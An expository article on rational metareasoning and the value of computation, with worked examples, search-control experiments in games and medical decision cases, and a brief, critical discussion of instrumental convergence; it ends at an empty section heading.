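# The value of computation: when an agent has reason to think more, and whether every goal supplies one

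## Thinking as an action with a price

Rational metareasoning is the branch of decision theory that deals with agents that can either act now or think first. It treats a step of thinking, such as simulating a chess move or checking a line of a proof, as an action. The step takes time or energy but may lead to a better choice, so an agent can ask whether the likely improvement is worth it. Decision analysts and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers built the theory between the 1960s and the early 1990s, and cognitive scientists have since used it to study how people ration mental effort. It also bears on a philosophical argument that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to think more and to acquire a better mind.

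Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, describe a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for several miles. The rule for choosing is to take the route with the highest probability of arriving on time. The rule is simple but hard to apply, because the possible futures keep branching and the exit is getting closer. The driver therefore also has to decide how long to think, how far ahead to look and what to think about. Pulling over to think would probably improve the choice of route, but it would also use up some of the minutes the driver is trying to save.

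The driver's rule is a case of maximising expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximising expected utility.

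Standard decision theory defines which action is best but leaves out the work of finding it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A designer can settle for a program that eventually reaches the right answer, but it may take far too long. Their example is a chess program that picks the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long to do it. Medical programs have a similar problem. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz noted that calculating probabilities in the networks of diseases and symptoms they use can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

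The agent therefore has two decisions to make, and *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual names for them. The object-level decision is which action to carry out in the real world, such as taking the exit. The metalevel decision is which computations to carry out beforehand. A computation is any step of thinking that can change the agent's estimates of its options, such as picturing the next mile of each road.

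Utility, in this theory, depends only on the external state of the world, as Liu (1999) notes in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the 1991 book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Thinking hard about a traffic jam does nothing to the jam. Apart from what it costs, a computation can matter only through the action that the agent takes afterwards. (Somebody who does crosswords for fun falls outside the theory, or at least outside this form of it.)

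### From the value of information to the value of computation

The idea began with a theory of what information is worth to someone making a decision, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard published in 1966. For example, a geological survey has no value to an oil company that will drill regardless of what the survey finds. The survey's value comes from the drilling decisions it would change, and the company can calculate that value before paying for the survey by considering each possible finding and how likely it is.

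James Matheson saw in 1968 that the same reasoning applies to analysis. According to Horvitz, Matheson took a bidding problem that Howard had proposed and asked what further analysis of it would be worth. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. Hay and colleagues treat these two papers as the origin of the subject.

Moving from surveys to analysis raises a problem, because a survey brings in facts from outside, whereas a computation works only with what the agent already has. A chess program that searches deeper gets no new facts about the rules or the position. It works out consequences of those facts, which an ideal reasoner would already have known. The theory deals with this by assigning probabilities to the possible results of an unfinished calculation, as it would to the possible findings of a survey. According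 to Hay and colleagues, Russell and Wefald's contribution included an explicit model of what computations might produce.

Good also distinguished two types of rationality. Type I rationality is consistency with the axioms of decision theory, however much reasoning that takes. Type II rationality is, in the words Russell and Subramanian quote, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Accounts differ on when Good drew the distinction. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1971 paper, while Hay and colleagues date the phrase to sometime after the 1968 chess proposal. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace it to 1952.

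Another response to limited computing power was already well established by then. Since the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon and his colleagues had studied agents that "satisfice", meaning they deliberate until they find an option that meets a preset standard and then stop. Horvitz objected in 1987 that such simple rules may fall far short of a more careful analysis, and that the losses could be serious when the stakes are high. He proposed keeping decision theory and applying it one level up, to the choice of how to reason. Under this approach, resource limits can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics", because a crude rule of thumb can have a higher expected value than a full analysis that takes too long.

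Horvitz split the value of a piece of reasoning into an object-related part, which is how good the resulting action is, and an inference-related part, which covers the drawbacks of the reasoning itself, such as delay and memory use. Horvitz also counted the disadvantage to a physician who cannot follow the grounds for a program's recommendation. To subtract these drawbacks from the benefits, one has to measure both in the same unit.

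Russell and Wefald put the idea into practice in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They derived a formula for the expected value of a single search step and used it in a program that plays Othello. The program repeatedly carries out the step with the highest expected value after allowing for the time it takes. When no step is worth its time, the program makes the move that then looks best. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of looking ahead in such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to judge a position.

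Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, refined the method by letting the program consider one successor position at a time instead of a whole batch. Against an alpha-beta program searching to depth 2, the new version won 8 games and lost 8, and it examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search to depth 6, it won 6 games and lost 2, and it examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to settle which program plays better, and Russell calls the results preliminary, but the gap in positions is hard to attribute to luck. However, a count of positions leaves out the effort the program spends deciding which ones to examine.

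### What one computation is worth

The value of a computation, or VOC, is the expected value of the option that will look best after the computation, minus the expected value of the option that looks best now, minus the cost of the computation. In symbols, let μᵢ be the agent's current expected value for option i, and let μᵢ′ be its expected value for the same option once the computation has finished. Then

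VOC = E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] − maxᵢ μᵢ − c

Here "max" is the largest number among the options, E is an average over the computation's possible results, and c is the cost, in the same units as everything else. The gross value is the figure before subtracting c.

Thinking has value only because the agent chooses after seeing the result, which is why the maximum is inside the average. If the agent had to commit to an option before seeing the result, the gain would be zero, because the average of its later estimates for any option equals its present estimate.

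For example, an agent may have to choose between two options. Option A is worth 0.6 for certain. Option B is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent considers these equally likely, so B's expected value is 0.5. If the agent acts at once, it takes A and gets 0.6.

Suppose a computation would reveal B's value. Half the time B is worth 1, and the agent switches to it. Otherwise B is worth 0, and the agent stays with A. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for acting at once, so the gross value of the computation is 0.2.

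The gain of 0.2 comes entirely from taking B only when it turns out to be good. Thinking does not make B itself any better. The agent's estimate of B will end up at 1 or 0, and the average of those is still 0.5. It must be, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise would already have had reason to raise it.

Few computations are this conclusive. Suppose one gives the right verdict on B 80% of the time, whether B is worth 1 or 0, and that favourable and unfavourable verdicts are equally likely. After a favourable verdict, B has an expected value of 0.8, so the agent takes it. After an unfavourable one, B's expected value is 0.2, so the agent keeps A, which is worth 0.6. The expected result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the gross value of the computation is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10.

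If a computation is right only 60% of the time, a favourable verdict raises B from 0.5 to 0.6, the same as A. An unfavourable verdict lowers B to 0.4. A is at least as good as B in both cases, so the agent's expected result stays at 0.6 and the computation's gross value is zero.

| How often the verdict is right | B after a favourable verdict | B after an unfavourable verdict | Expected result | Gross value | VOC if the cost is 0.05 |
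|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

A computation that is right with probability q has a gross value of 0.5 × (q − 0.6) when q is at least 0.6, and zero when q is between 0.5 and 0.6. A computation with cost c therefore breaks even at q = 0.6 + 2c, so a cost of 0.05 cancels the whole benefit of one that is right with probability 0.7.

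The 60% case is the one to remember. The verdict is real evidence, and it shifts the agent's estimate of B by a tenth in one direction or the other. An agent that rated its computations by how much it learned from them would give this one a positive score. But no result it could have would make the agent better off choosing something other than A, and so the agent should pay nothing for it. (This holds for the computation on its own; several such verdicts in a row could add up to enough evidence to lift B above A.)

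### Only a possible change of mind counts

A computation has value only if it might change the choice. Liu's summary of Russell and Wefald lists just two kinds of thinking that an agent should skip: thinking that is worth less than the time it takes, and thinking that cannot make a difference.

Russell's formula for game search makes the point in a slightly different form. Let α be the value of the move that currently looks best, and let p(x) be the probability density for the new value x that a computation will give to some rival move. The expected benefit of the computation is

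∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, over all x greater than α.

If the rival ends up worse than the current favourite, how far it falls below α doesn't matter, because the program will not play it either way. In the A-or-B example, α is 0.6, and half the time the 80% verdict gives B a new value of 0.8. That exceeds α by 0.2, and half of 0.2 is the 0.10 in the table. This version of the formula covers computations about a rival. A computation about the current favourite has value because it might lower the favourite's value below the runner-up's.

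An agent can sometimes tell that a computation is worthless without estimating any probabilities. Suppose a chess program is considering a move to which the opponent has two replies, and it has already found that one of them refutes the move. Examining the other reply can't rescue the move, because the opponent will play the refutation. Russell calls the position after that other reply irrelevant, because no change in its value can change which move looks best. Alpha-beta search skips branches for much the same reason. The value of computation adds a way to rank the remaining branches, some of which could matter but very probably won't.

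The value of a computation also depends on how close the options are in expected value. Suppose B and the computation that settles its value stay the same, and only A changes. If A is worth 0.95, the computation is worth only 0.025, because even a perfect B would be only a slight improvement. If A is worth 0.5, the two options are level and the computation is worth the most, 0.25. If A is worth 0.1, the agent starts out preferring B and the computation is worth 0.05, because half the time it reveals that B is worth nothing and the agent gains 0.1 by switching to A. So thinking is most valuable when the leading options are close in expected value and at least one of them is very uncertain. Hay and colleagues criticize classical game programs on similar grounds, because they can waste effort exploring unpromising or highly predictable lines to great depth.

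### A case where the cost is less tidy

Horvitz and colleagues worked through a medical example in 1989 that has the same structure but higher stakes. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly shows signs of breathing difficulty. If she has respiratory failure and nobody treats it, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, a mechanical ventilator could harm her, because a patient with severe lung disease may take a long time to come off it and may catch pneumonia in the meantime. Given utilities for the four combinations of condition and treatment, the ventilator is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold.

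A program estimates that probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables by narrowing an upper and a lower bound. The gap between the bounds halved roughly every 36 seconds on the group's 17-megahertz computer. One way of dividing the network produced 144 subproblems of about 12 seconds each, so an exact answer would take nearly half an hour. But the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. Once both bounds are above the threshold, more precision cannot change the recommendation, so further computation has a gross value of zero. In sample cases, the group found that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the full computation was complete.

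A constant c does not fully capture the harm of delay in this example. Delay hurts the patient if she is in respiratory failure, and the group assumed that it makes no difference if she is not. The harm from another minute's thought therefore depends on whether she is in respiratory failure, which is what the program is trying to work out. It also depends on the action, since waiting reduces the benefit of the ventilator but does not change the value of doing nothing. The threshold also moves as time passes.

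In general, the cost of a computation could differ for each action that might follow it. According to Liu's summary, Russell and Wefald reach the simpler formula by assuming first that the cost is the same whichever action follows, and then that it depends only on how long the computation takes. When those assumptions fail, one can drop the separate cost c and include the effect of delay in the utilities, comparing the best action at the later time with the best action now, as Horvitz and colleagues do. The constant c is a convenient simplification that works well for a game against the clock but poorly for a deteriorating patient.

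### Perfect information and perfect computation

An agent often wants to know whether it is worth thinking about a decision at all, before it looks at particular computations. The value of perfect information helps with this. It is the expected gain from learning the true value of every option before choosing:

E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ

where Uᵢ is the true value of option i. For A and B it comes to 0.2, the same as the gross value of the computation that settles B. No amount of thinking about these two options can be worth more than that, however clever it is. If the cheapest available computation costs 0.25, the agent should take A and get on with its day.

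The value of thinking can fall well below this ceiling. Horvitz and colleagues define a separate quantity, the expected value of perfect computation, as the value of getting the final result of one's own calculation instantly. In the hospital case, that result is the correct probability of respiratory failure given the symptoms, not knowledge of whether the patient is in respiratory failure. If B is a bet on a coin that nobody has tossed yet, perfect information about B is still worth 0.2, but thinking cannot supply it, so the value of perfect computation is zero. An agent that confused the two quantities would waste time thinking about the toss.

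All of these figures are forecasts, because the agent has to estimate how likely each result of a computation is before doing it. The formula is only as good as those estimates. Horvitz and colleagues based theirs on measurements of how fast the bounds had closed in earlier runs. Russell and Wefald's Othello program used statistics on how much a position's estimated value tends to shift when the program looks one move further. Metareasoning also takes effort, since the agent has to make these forecasts, and they can be wrong.

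### Three claims that are easy to run together

The idea that thinking can be worth the resources it uses leads easily to much larger conclusions about what intelligent agents will want. The argument for those conclusions relies on three claims of very different strength.

*Some thinking is worth its cost.* In the example, a verdict on B that is right 80% of the time and costs 0.05 leaves the agent 0.05 better off on average. For thinking to be worthwhile in this way, the options must differ in value by the agent's own standards, the agent must be unsure which is best, and some possible result must be able to change its choice, at a cost below the expected gain. These conditions are common in ordinary life, but an agent that is indifferent between all its options has no reason of this kind to think about them.

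More thinking is not always better. The 60% verdict is not worth getting at any price above zero, and the driver who deliberates past the exit has lost the choice altogether. A more interesting question is whether free thinking could ever make a decision worse in expectation. The gross value in the table never falls below zero, and there is a proof that it never can under standard assumptions, though how far those assumptions hold for minds that reason imperfectly is a further question. Even where they do hold, free thinking does not always help, since the gross value can be zero, as it is for the 60% verdict.

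The formula gives some initial support to the claim that an agent with any goal has reason to improve its own mind, because the formula doesn't depend on what the goal is. The 0.6 and the 1 could measure lives saved, games won or paper clips made, and the arithmetic would be the same. This fits well with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) will pursue some of the same means.

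But the formula gives the value of one computation, for one decision, by an agent whose abilities don't change. An agent that makes a lasting improvement to its mind uses resources now and benefits only through later decisions, which may be many, few or none. It must also consider whether its improved self would still pursue the same goal. And "any goal" includes some very modest ones. An agent that wants only to press the button in front of it within the next minute, and can see that the button works, would gain nothing from a year of study. If it were not quite sure that the button works, it would have a reason to think, but only within that minute.

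## Choosing a series of computations and knowing when to stop

The formula for the value of a computation treats each computation as the last before the agent acts, but real deliberation seldom works like that. A chess player considers a capture, notices something odd about the opponent's reply, checks the reply, and then decides against the capture. The first look did not change the player's choice, but without it the player would not have known what to check. An agent therefore has to judge a step of thinking partly by the further steps it might lead to.

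Hay and colleagues do this by treating a whole deliberation as a single decision problem, the metalevel decision process. It is a kind of Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice brings a reward and leads, with some probability, to a new state. Each state here is the list of results that the agent's computations have given so far, whereas states in these models are usually situations in the world, such as the positions of a robot. The list of results determines what the agent believes about each option, so the states are in effect states of belief.

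In each state the agent can run one of the available computations or stop. Running a computation has a reward of −c and adds one result to the list. The agent doesn't know which result it will get, but its current beliefs give each possible result a probability. When the agent stops, the process ends. It takes the option with the highest expected value, maxᵢ μᵢ, and receives that value as its reward.

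A policy is a rule that picks a move in every state. Starting from state s, a policy is worth

V(s) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N) − cN]

where N is the number of computations the agent runs before stopping and S_N is the state in which it stops. N can vary from one run to the next, because the agent may go on after a puzzling result and stop after a clear one. The best policy compares stopping with the best continuation:

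V*(s) = max{ maxᵢ μᵢ(s), maxₖ (E[V*(s′)] − c) }

Here k ranges over the available computations, and s′ is the state that computation k leads to. The value of a computation now includes the best use of the computations that could follow it. Tuisov calls this the dynamic value of computation in *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), and shows that the agent should stop exactly when no available computation has a dynamic value above zero. Tuisov also points out that solving these equations is generally as hard as solving the original problem. Much of the theory therefore consists of limits on what the best policy can do and of policies that come close to it with less computation.

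### How much thinking a decision can justify

Hay and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every problem of this form. The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation:

E[N] ≤ (E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ) / c

The best policy does at least as well as stopping immediately, so the expected improvement in the decision must be at least c × E[N], the expected utility lost to computing. Thinking can't improve the decision by more than perfect information would, so c × E[N] can't exceed the value of perfect information.

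In the earlier example, option A was worth 0.6 for certain and option B was equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so perfect information was worth 0.2. If each computation reduces utility by 0.05, the agent should run at most 4 on average. The limit rises to 20 if the reduction is 0.01, and to 200 if it is 0.001. The best number may be far below these limits. If a single computation reveals B's value, the agent should stop after it, no matter how little another would reduce utility.

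It follows that the best policy stops with probability one. A policy with any real chance of going on for ever would have an infinite expected bill, and no decision could repay it. (Hay and colleagues assume that utilities lie between fixed limits. If they did not, perfect information could be infinitely valuable and the ceiling would mean nothing.)

For some problems there is also a limit on every single run. In the simplest, one option is worth a known amount λ. The other either succeeds, and is worth 1, or fails, and is worth 0. The agent doesn't know its success rate and at first considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each computation simulates this option once. After n simulations with s successes, the agent estimates the success rate at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so each new simulation shifts the estimate less than the ones before. The gross value of the next simulation is at most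 λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), and it reaches that figure only when the estimate is exactly level with λ. Once this falls to c, no later simulation can pay for itself either, and the best policy has stopped. The number of simulations is therefore never more than

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the cap is 247 simulations. Knowing the success rate exactly would be worth 0.125, so the best policy runs at most 125 simulations on average, though it could run more if successes and failures stay nearly equal. The cap also makes the best policy possible to calculate, because only 30,876 combinations of successes and failures add up to 247 or less, and a computer can work backwards through all of them.

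Hay and colleagues write in their introduction that an optimal policy may "compute forever", which seems to contradict their theorem. Their example clears this up. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent initially considers these rates equally likely. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

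If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue while the lead is −1, 0 or 1, and to stop when it reaches 2 or −2. Two simulations starting from level bring the agent back to level with probability 4/9. (The paper prints 1/3, but its numbers give 4/9.) The agent then has the same reason to continue as it had at the start, however many simulations it has already run. On average it stops after 3.6 simulations. The chance that it is still going after 20 is about 3 in 10,000. That chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so no fixed number of simulations guarantees a decision, although the probability that the agent never stops is zero.

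### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

The simplest workable policy is to apply the formula for a single computation repeatedly. At each step, the agent runs the computation with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy. An agent following it tends to stop too early, because changing its mind often takes more than one computation.

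In the A-or-B example, suppose each verdict on B is right 60% of the time and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01. A single verdict is worth nothing on its own, so the myopic policy takes A immediately. But an agent could instead get one verdict, then get a second only if the first favours B.

| Verdicts on B | Probability | B's expected value | Choice | Gain over taking A at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
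| Unfavourable | 0.50 | 0.40 | A | 0 |
| Favourable, then unfavourable | 0.24 | 0.50 | A | 0 |
| Favourable, then favourable | 0.26 | 0.69 | B | 0.092 |

The gross value of this plan is 0.26 × 0.092 = 0.024. The agent always gets the first verdict and gets the second only half the time, so computation subtracts 0.015 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.009. The myopic policy gives up this small gain. If the agent gets one verdict each way, B is back at 0.5, where the plan was worth starting, so it is worth starting again. Restarting each time this happens raises the net gain to about 0.012.

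In the example with the two possible success rates, the myopic policy stops after one simulation, because a second could at worst turn a lead of 1 into a tie, which gives no reason to switch. Its net gain is about 0.023, compared with 0.032 for the best policy.

The myopic policy may stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it would run some computation, the best policy would continue too. So if one more step is worth its cost by itself, the agent can conclude that it should not act yet. If no single step is worth its cost, the agent can conclude that it should stop only if the same is true in every state it could reach by thinking further. That condition fails for A and B, because after one favourable verdict, a second verdict has a gross value of 0.048, nearly five times its cost.

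*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that refine an answer in rounds. If W_d is the value of acting after d rounds, F_d is the best value the agent can get from that point, and each further round subtracts c, then F_d is the larger of W_d and F_{d+1} − c. Suppose acting is worth 0.60 at the start, 0.60 after one round and 0.65 after two, and c is 0.01. The agent should think for two rounds even though the first brings no improvement, because it ends up with 0.65 − 0.02 = 0.63 instead of the 0.60 it would get by acting immediately.

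A computation can also lead to later gains by making new computations possible. In a search tree, examining a move exposes the replies to it, which the program can then examine. Tuisov notes that a one-step calculation may assign zero value to examining a move even when everything useful lies just below it in the tree. At that point the agent may have learned only where to look next, without gathering any evidence towards a decision.

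In practice, this matters more in some problems than in others. Russell and Wefald's Othello program beat alpha-beta search even though it treated each search step as the last, an assumption they showed to be "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues found a clear loss when they tested several policies on choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties per simulation. They scored each policy by how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the total penalty for its simulations. As the penalty per simulation shrank, the myopic policy soon stopped improving. It kept getting stuck at points where no single simulation could change its choice, and a smaller penalty didn't help there.

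### Looking further, but at one option at a time

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which works when each computation gives information about only one option. For each option, the agent calculates how much it could gain from the best possible series of computations about that option alone, treating the best of the others as a fixed alternative. It then runs the first computation of the most promising series, looks at the result and repeats the calculation.

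This splits one huge problem into many small ones. For options that either succeed or fail, each small problem has the form with the known value λ, so no series is longer than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. The agent can solve these problems once in advance, for a range of values of λ (the experiments used 129), and look up the answers later. In the A-or-B example, where only B is uncertain, the blinkered policy is the best policy. In the test with 25 options, it did significantly better than every other policy tried. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the myopic and blinkered policies as benchmarks for a policy learned from experience.

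The blinkered policy can miss plans that involve several options, such as checking one and then another if the first disappoints. Because it recalculates after each result, it may well make the second check, but it doesn't account for that possibility when deciding whether to start.

Another example from Hay and colleagues shows why such plans are hard to find. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. Finding out the value of option 1 or option 2 takes 0.2 off the agent's final result each time. If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should start with option 1, which gives an expected result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2. If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with option 1. The order reverses because learning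 that option 2 is worth only 0.25 is more useful when the agent can take option 3 for 1 instead. Raising the value of an option that the agent already knows can therefore change which of the other options it should think about first.

This rules out a convenient policy that is optimal in some problems, which is to score each option independently of the others and always examine the one with the highest score. The economist Martin Weitzman found such a rule in 1979 for an agent choosing among closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. Weitzman's agent has to open a box before taking it, but an agent that is thinking about its options can usually take one without examining it any further. In *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved that this freedom makes finding the best policy NP-hard, which means that there is very probably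 no method that is fast in every case. They also gave an efficient method that gets as close to the best expected result as one likes, so an agent that accepts 99% of that result has a far easier problem than one that insists on all of it.

### Why simulating a move is different from betting on it

Many game programs ignore all this when they choose which simulations to run. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT, a method that became the core of the successful Go program MoGo. It treats the choice of move at each point in the game as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new ones against playing the one that has paid best so far. UCT scores each move by its average result plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried, then simulates the move with the highest score.

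But simulating a bad move does not lose the game. Hay and colleagues point out that every poor pull reduces a gambler's winnings, whereas simulating a bad move takes about as much computation as simulating a good one. A bandit rule therefore puts too little effort into moves that currently look poor, some of which could turn out to be best. It also doesn't specify when to stop, because it is designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

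Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, patients who get the worse treatment suffer, so the losses during the trial matter. A company comparing formulas for a face cream cares mainly about the formula it finally sells. The total loss during testing is the cumulative regret, and the shortfall of the final choice is the simple regret.

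Bubeck and colleagues prove that the better a method's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse the guarantee it can give on simple regret. The best bandit rules try each inferior option a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so their simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of the number of trials. Testing every option equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. These results describe the long run, and they also show that with a small or moderate number of trials, bandit rules can still make a better final choice than equal testing does. This may help to explain why UCT worked so well.

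In a game, the agent can also think again after its first move. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, give an example with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then take one box. If you must choose the box blindly, the rooms are equally good. If you can look inside the boxes after entering, the room with five is better. For instance, if each box is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 100, a blind choice is worth 50 on average in either room. If you can look before taking a box, the room with two is worth about 67 and the room with five about 83. So the value of a move depends on how much thinking the agent expects to do after making it.

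Sezener and Dayan used this to build two search rules. They based the first on the assumption that the agent will make its next few moves before thinking any more, and the second on the assumption that it will resolve all its remaining uncertainty. In a small version of peg solitaire, the first rule did best when the program could run only a few simulations. With many simulations, the second matched the best of the competing methods. However, both rules take a lot of calculation, and Sezener and Dayan say that they may be worth using only when the simulations themselves take a lot of computation.

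Hay and colleagues tested their approach in Go, using the program Pachi on a 9×9 board. They replaced UCT only at the root of the search tree and kept it deeper down. Their version stopped early when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against ordinary UCT, far more than luck would explain. But they chose the threshold by trying several values against the same opponent, which was not Pachi's strongest version. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, a few extra simulations later in the game helped little.

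The threshold was 10⁻⁶, on a scale where a win is worth 1. Aside from the time it takes, running a simulation now means the agent can run one fewer later, so it gives up whatever that later simulation would have been worth.

### How delay sets the cost

Outside games, the harm from thinking longer often comes from what happens in the meantime. In the intensive-care case that Horvitz and colleagues studied, a patient waited while a program narrowed its estimate of the probability that the patient was in respiratory failure. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes how to quantify the harm from such delays.

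Horvitz and Rutledge ask a decision maker to compare being treated for the emergency after a delay of t seconds with taking a gamble. The gamble kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, and otherwise lets life go on as if the emergency had never happened. The value of p at which the two options seem equally good measures how bad treatment at time t is. Any increase in p as t grows measures the harm from the delay. They express this harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the harm of leaving a condition untreated can be given in micromorts per second.

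Their program, Protos, repeatedly compares the expected harm from delay with the expected benefit of computing a little longer. In one test, it had to decide whether to recommend dangerous ventilation therapy for a possible life-threatening breathing problem. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy based on a partial result. The full calculation later supported the same decision, though Horvitz and Rutledge warn that this won't always happen. When they reran the case assuming that delay would do less harm, Protos computed for 40 seconds, until it had proved that no further computation could change its recommendation.

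The medical evidence and the computer were the same both times, but the program computed for twice as long because the penalty for each second of delay had changed. Protos could also adjust this penalty to the patient, using age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level.

Horvitz and Seiver, in *Time-Critical Action* (1997), distinguish urgency, where the loss from delay keeps growing with time, from a deadline, where waiting does little or no harm until a certain moment and a great deal after it. The driver approaching the last exit faces a deadline. Often the agent doesn't know exactly when the deadline will come, and then each extra second carries some risk of missing it. Horvitz and Seiver measure the loss from waiting as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. They worked with trauma surgeons to apply this measure to deciding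 which casualties most urgently need transport to hospital.

When computing does harm mainly through delay, the cost of one computation, c, is roughly the harm per second multiplied by the seconds it takes. A faster computer therefore lowers c even if the patient's condition is just as urgent. On a machine a thousand times faster than the one in the intensive-care study, each step would do the patient a thousandth as much harm.

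### The ratio of stakes to cost

An agent's average number of computations can be at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information measures what is at stake in the choice, given how unsure the agent is, and c measures how much one computation takes away from the same goal. Both are in the same units, so the limit doesn't depend on the units. Suppose that A is worth 600 paper clips, that B is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or none, and that each computation uses up resources that could have made 10 clips. Perfect information is then worth 200 clips, so the limit is 20 computations on average. The limit was also 20 in the earlier example, where A was worth 0.6 and each computation used up 0.01.

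An agent therefore cannot get a reason to think longer just by wanting its goal more intensely. Multiplying all its utilities by a thousand multiplies both the expected gain from thinking and the utility lost by thinking by a thousand. The agent has reason to think longer if the difference between the options is larger compared with the other uses of its time, if it is more uncertain about which option is best, or if computation uses less time or other resources.

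Thinking also tends to reduce the reason to think more. On average, each computation lowers the remaining value of perfect information by exactly the computation's gross value. A single result can raise that remaining value. For example, one favourable 60% verdict on B raises it from 0.20 to 0.24, because A and B are now level. An unfavourable verdict lowers it to 0.16, and the average stays at 0.20 because the verdict is worth nothing by itself. Over a whole deliberation, the expected gains can't add up to more than the agent stood to gain from perfect information at the start.

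So as long as c stays above some fixed positive amount and the stakes are finite, an agent has reason to do only a limited amount of thinking about any one decision. The limit disappears only as c approaches zero, and even then the agent may run out of useful things to compute, as it does when one computation settles B. But if c is small and there is always another slightly informative check to run, a very small doubt can justify many checks. Suppose an agent believes there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it has failed at its task, and that it could still fix the failure. Removing the doubt is worth at most a billionth of the task's value. If c is a trillionth of the task's value, the agent has reason to run at most 1,000 checks. If c is zero, there is no limit, which is the situation of the machine imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that checks its paper clips endlessly.

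## Whether thinking can make a decision worse

Every computation so far has had a gross value of zero or more, so thinking could leave the agent worse off, on average, only by using up time or other resources. I. J. Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) proves that considering free evidence before deciding cannot leave an agent worse off on average. The proof extends to free computation only under conditions that real minds may not meet.

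### The proof

Call the agent's present favourite option j, so that μⱼ = maxᵢ μᵢ. Whatever result the computation gives, the best option afterwards has an estimate at least as high as option j's, because j is still one of the options:

maxᵢ μᵢ′ ≥ μⱼ′

This holds for every possible result, so it also holds on average, and E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] ≥ E[μⱼ′]. The average of the agent's later estimates of j equals its present estimate, μⱼ. Therefore

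E[maxᵢ μᵢ′] ≥ maxᵢ μᵢ

The gross value is the left side minus the right side, so it can't be negative. It is zero when no possible result would make the agent prefer another option to its current favourite. Intuitively, an agent that loses nothing by thinking can always still do what it would have done without thinking.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the result back beyond Good. Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in 1954, and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey argued with a graph, which here would plot the value of the best available action against the probability that B succeeds. With A worth 0.6, the line is flat at 0.6 until the probability reaches 0.6, and then it rises. The 80% verdict moves the agent's probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, and the average result is 0.7, compared with 0.6 on the line at the starting point.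 Because the line only bends upwards, the average of two points on it can never lie below it.

### What the proof assumes

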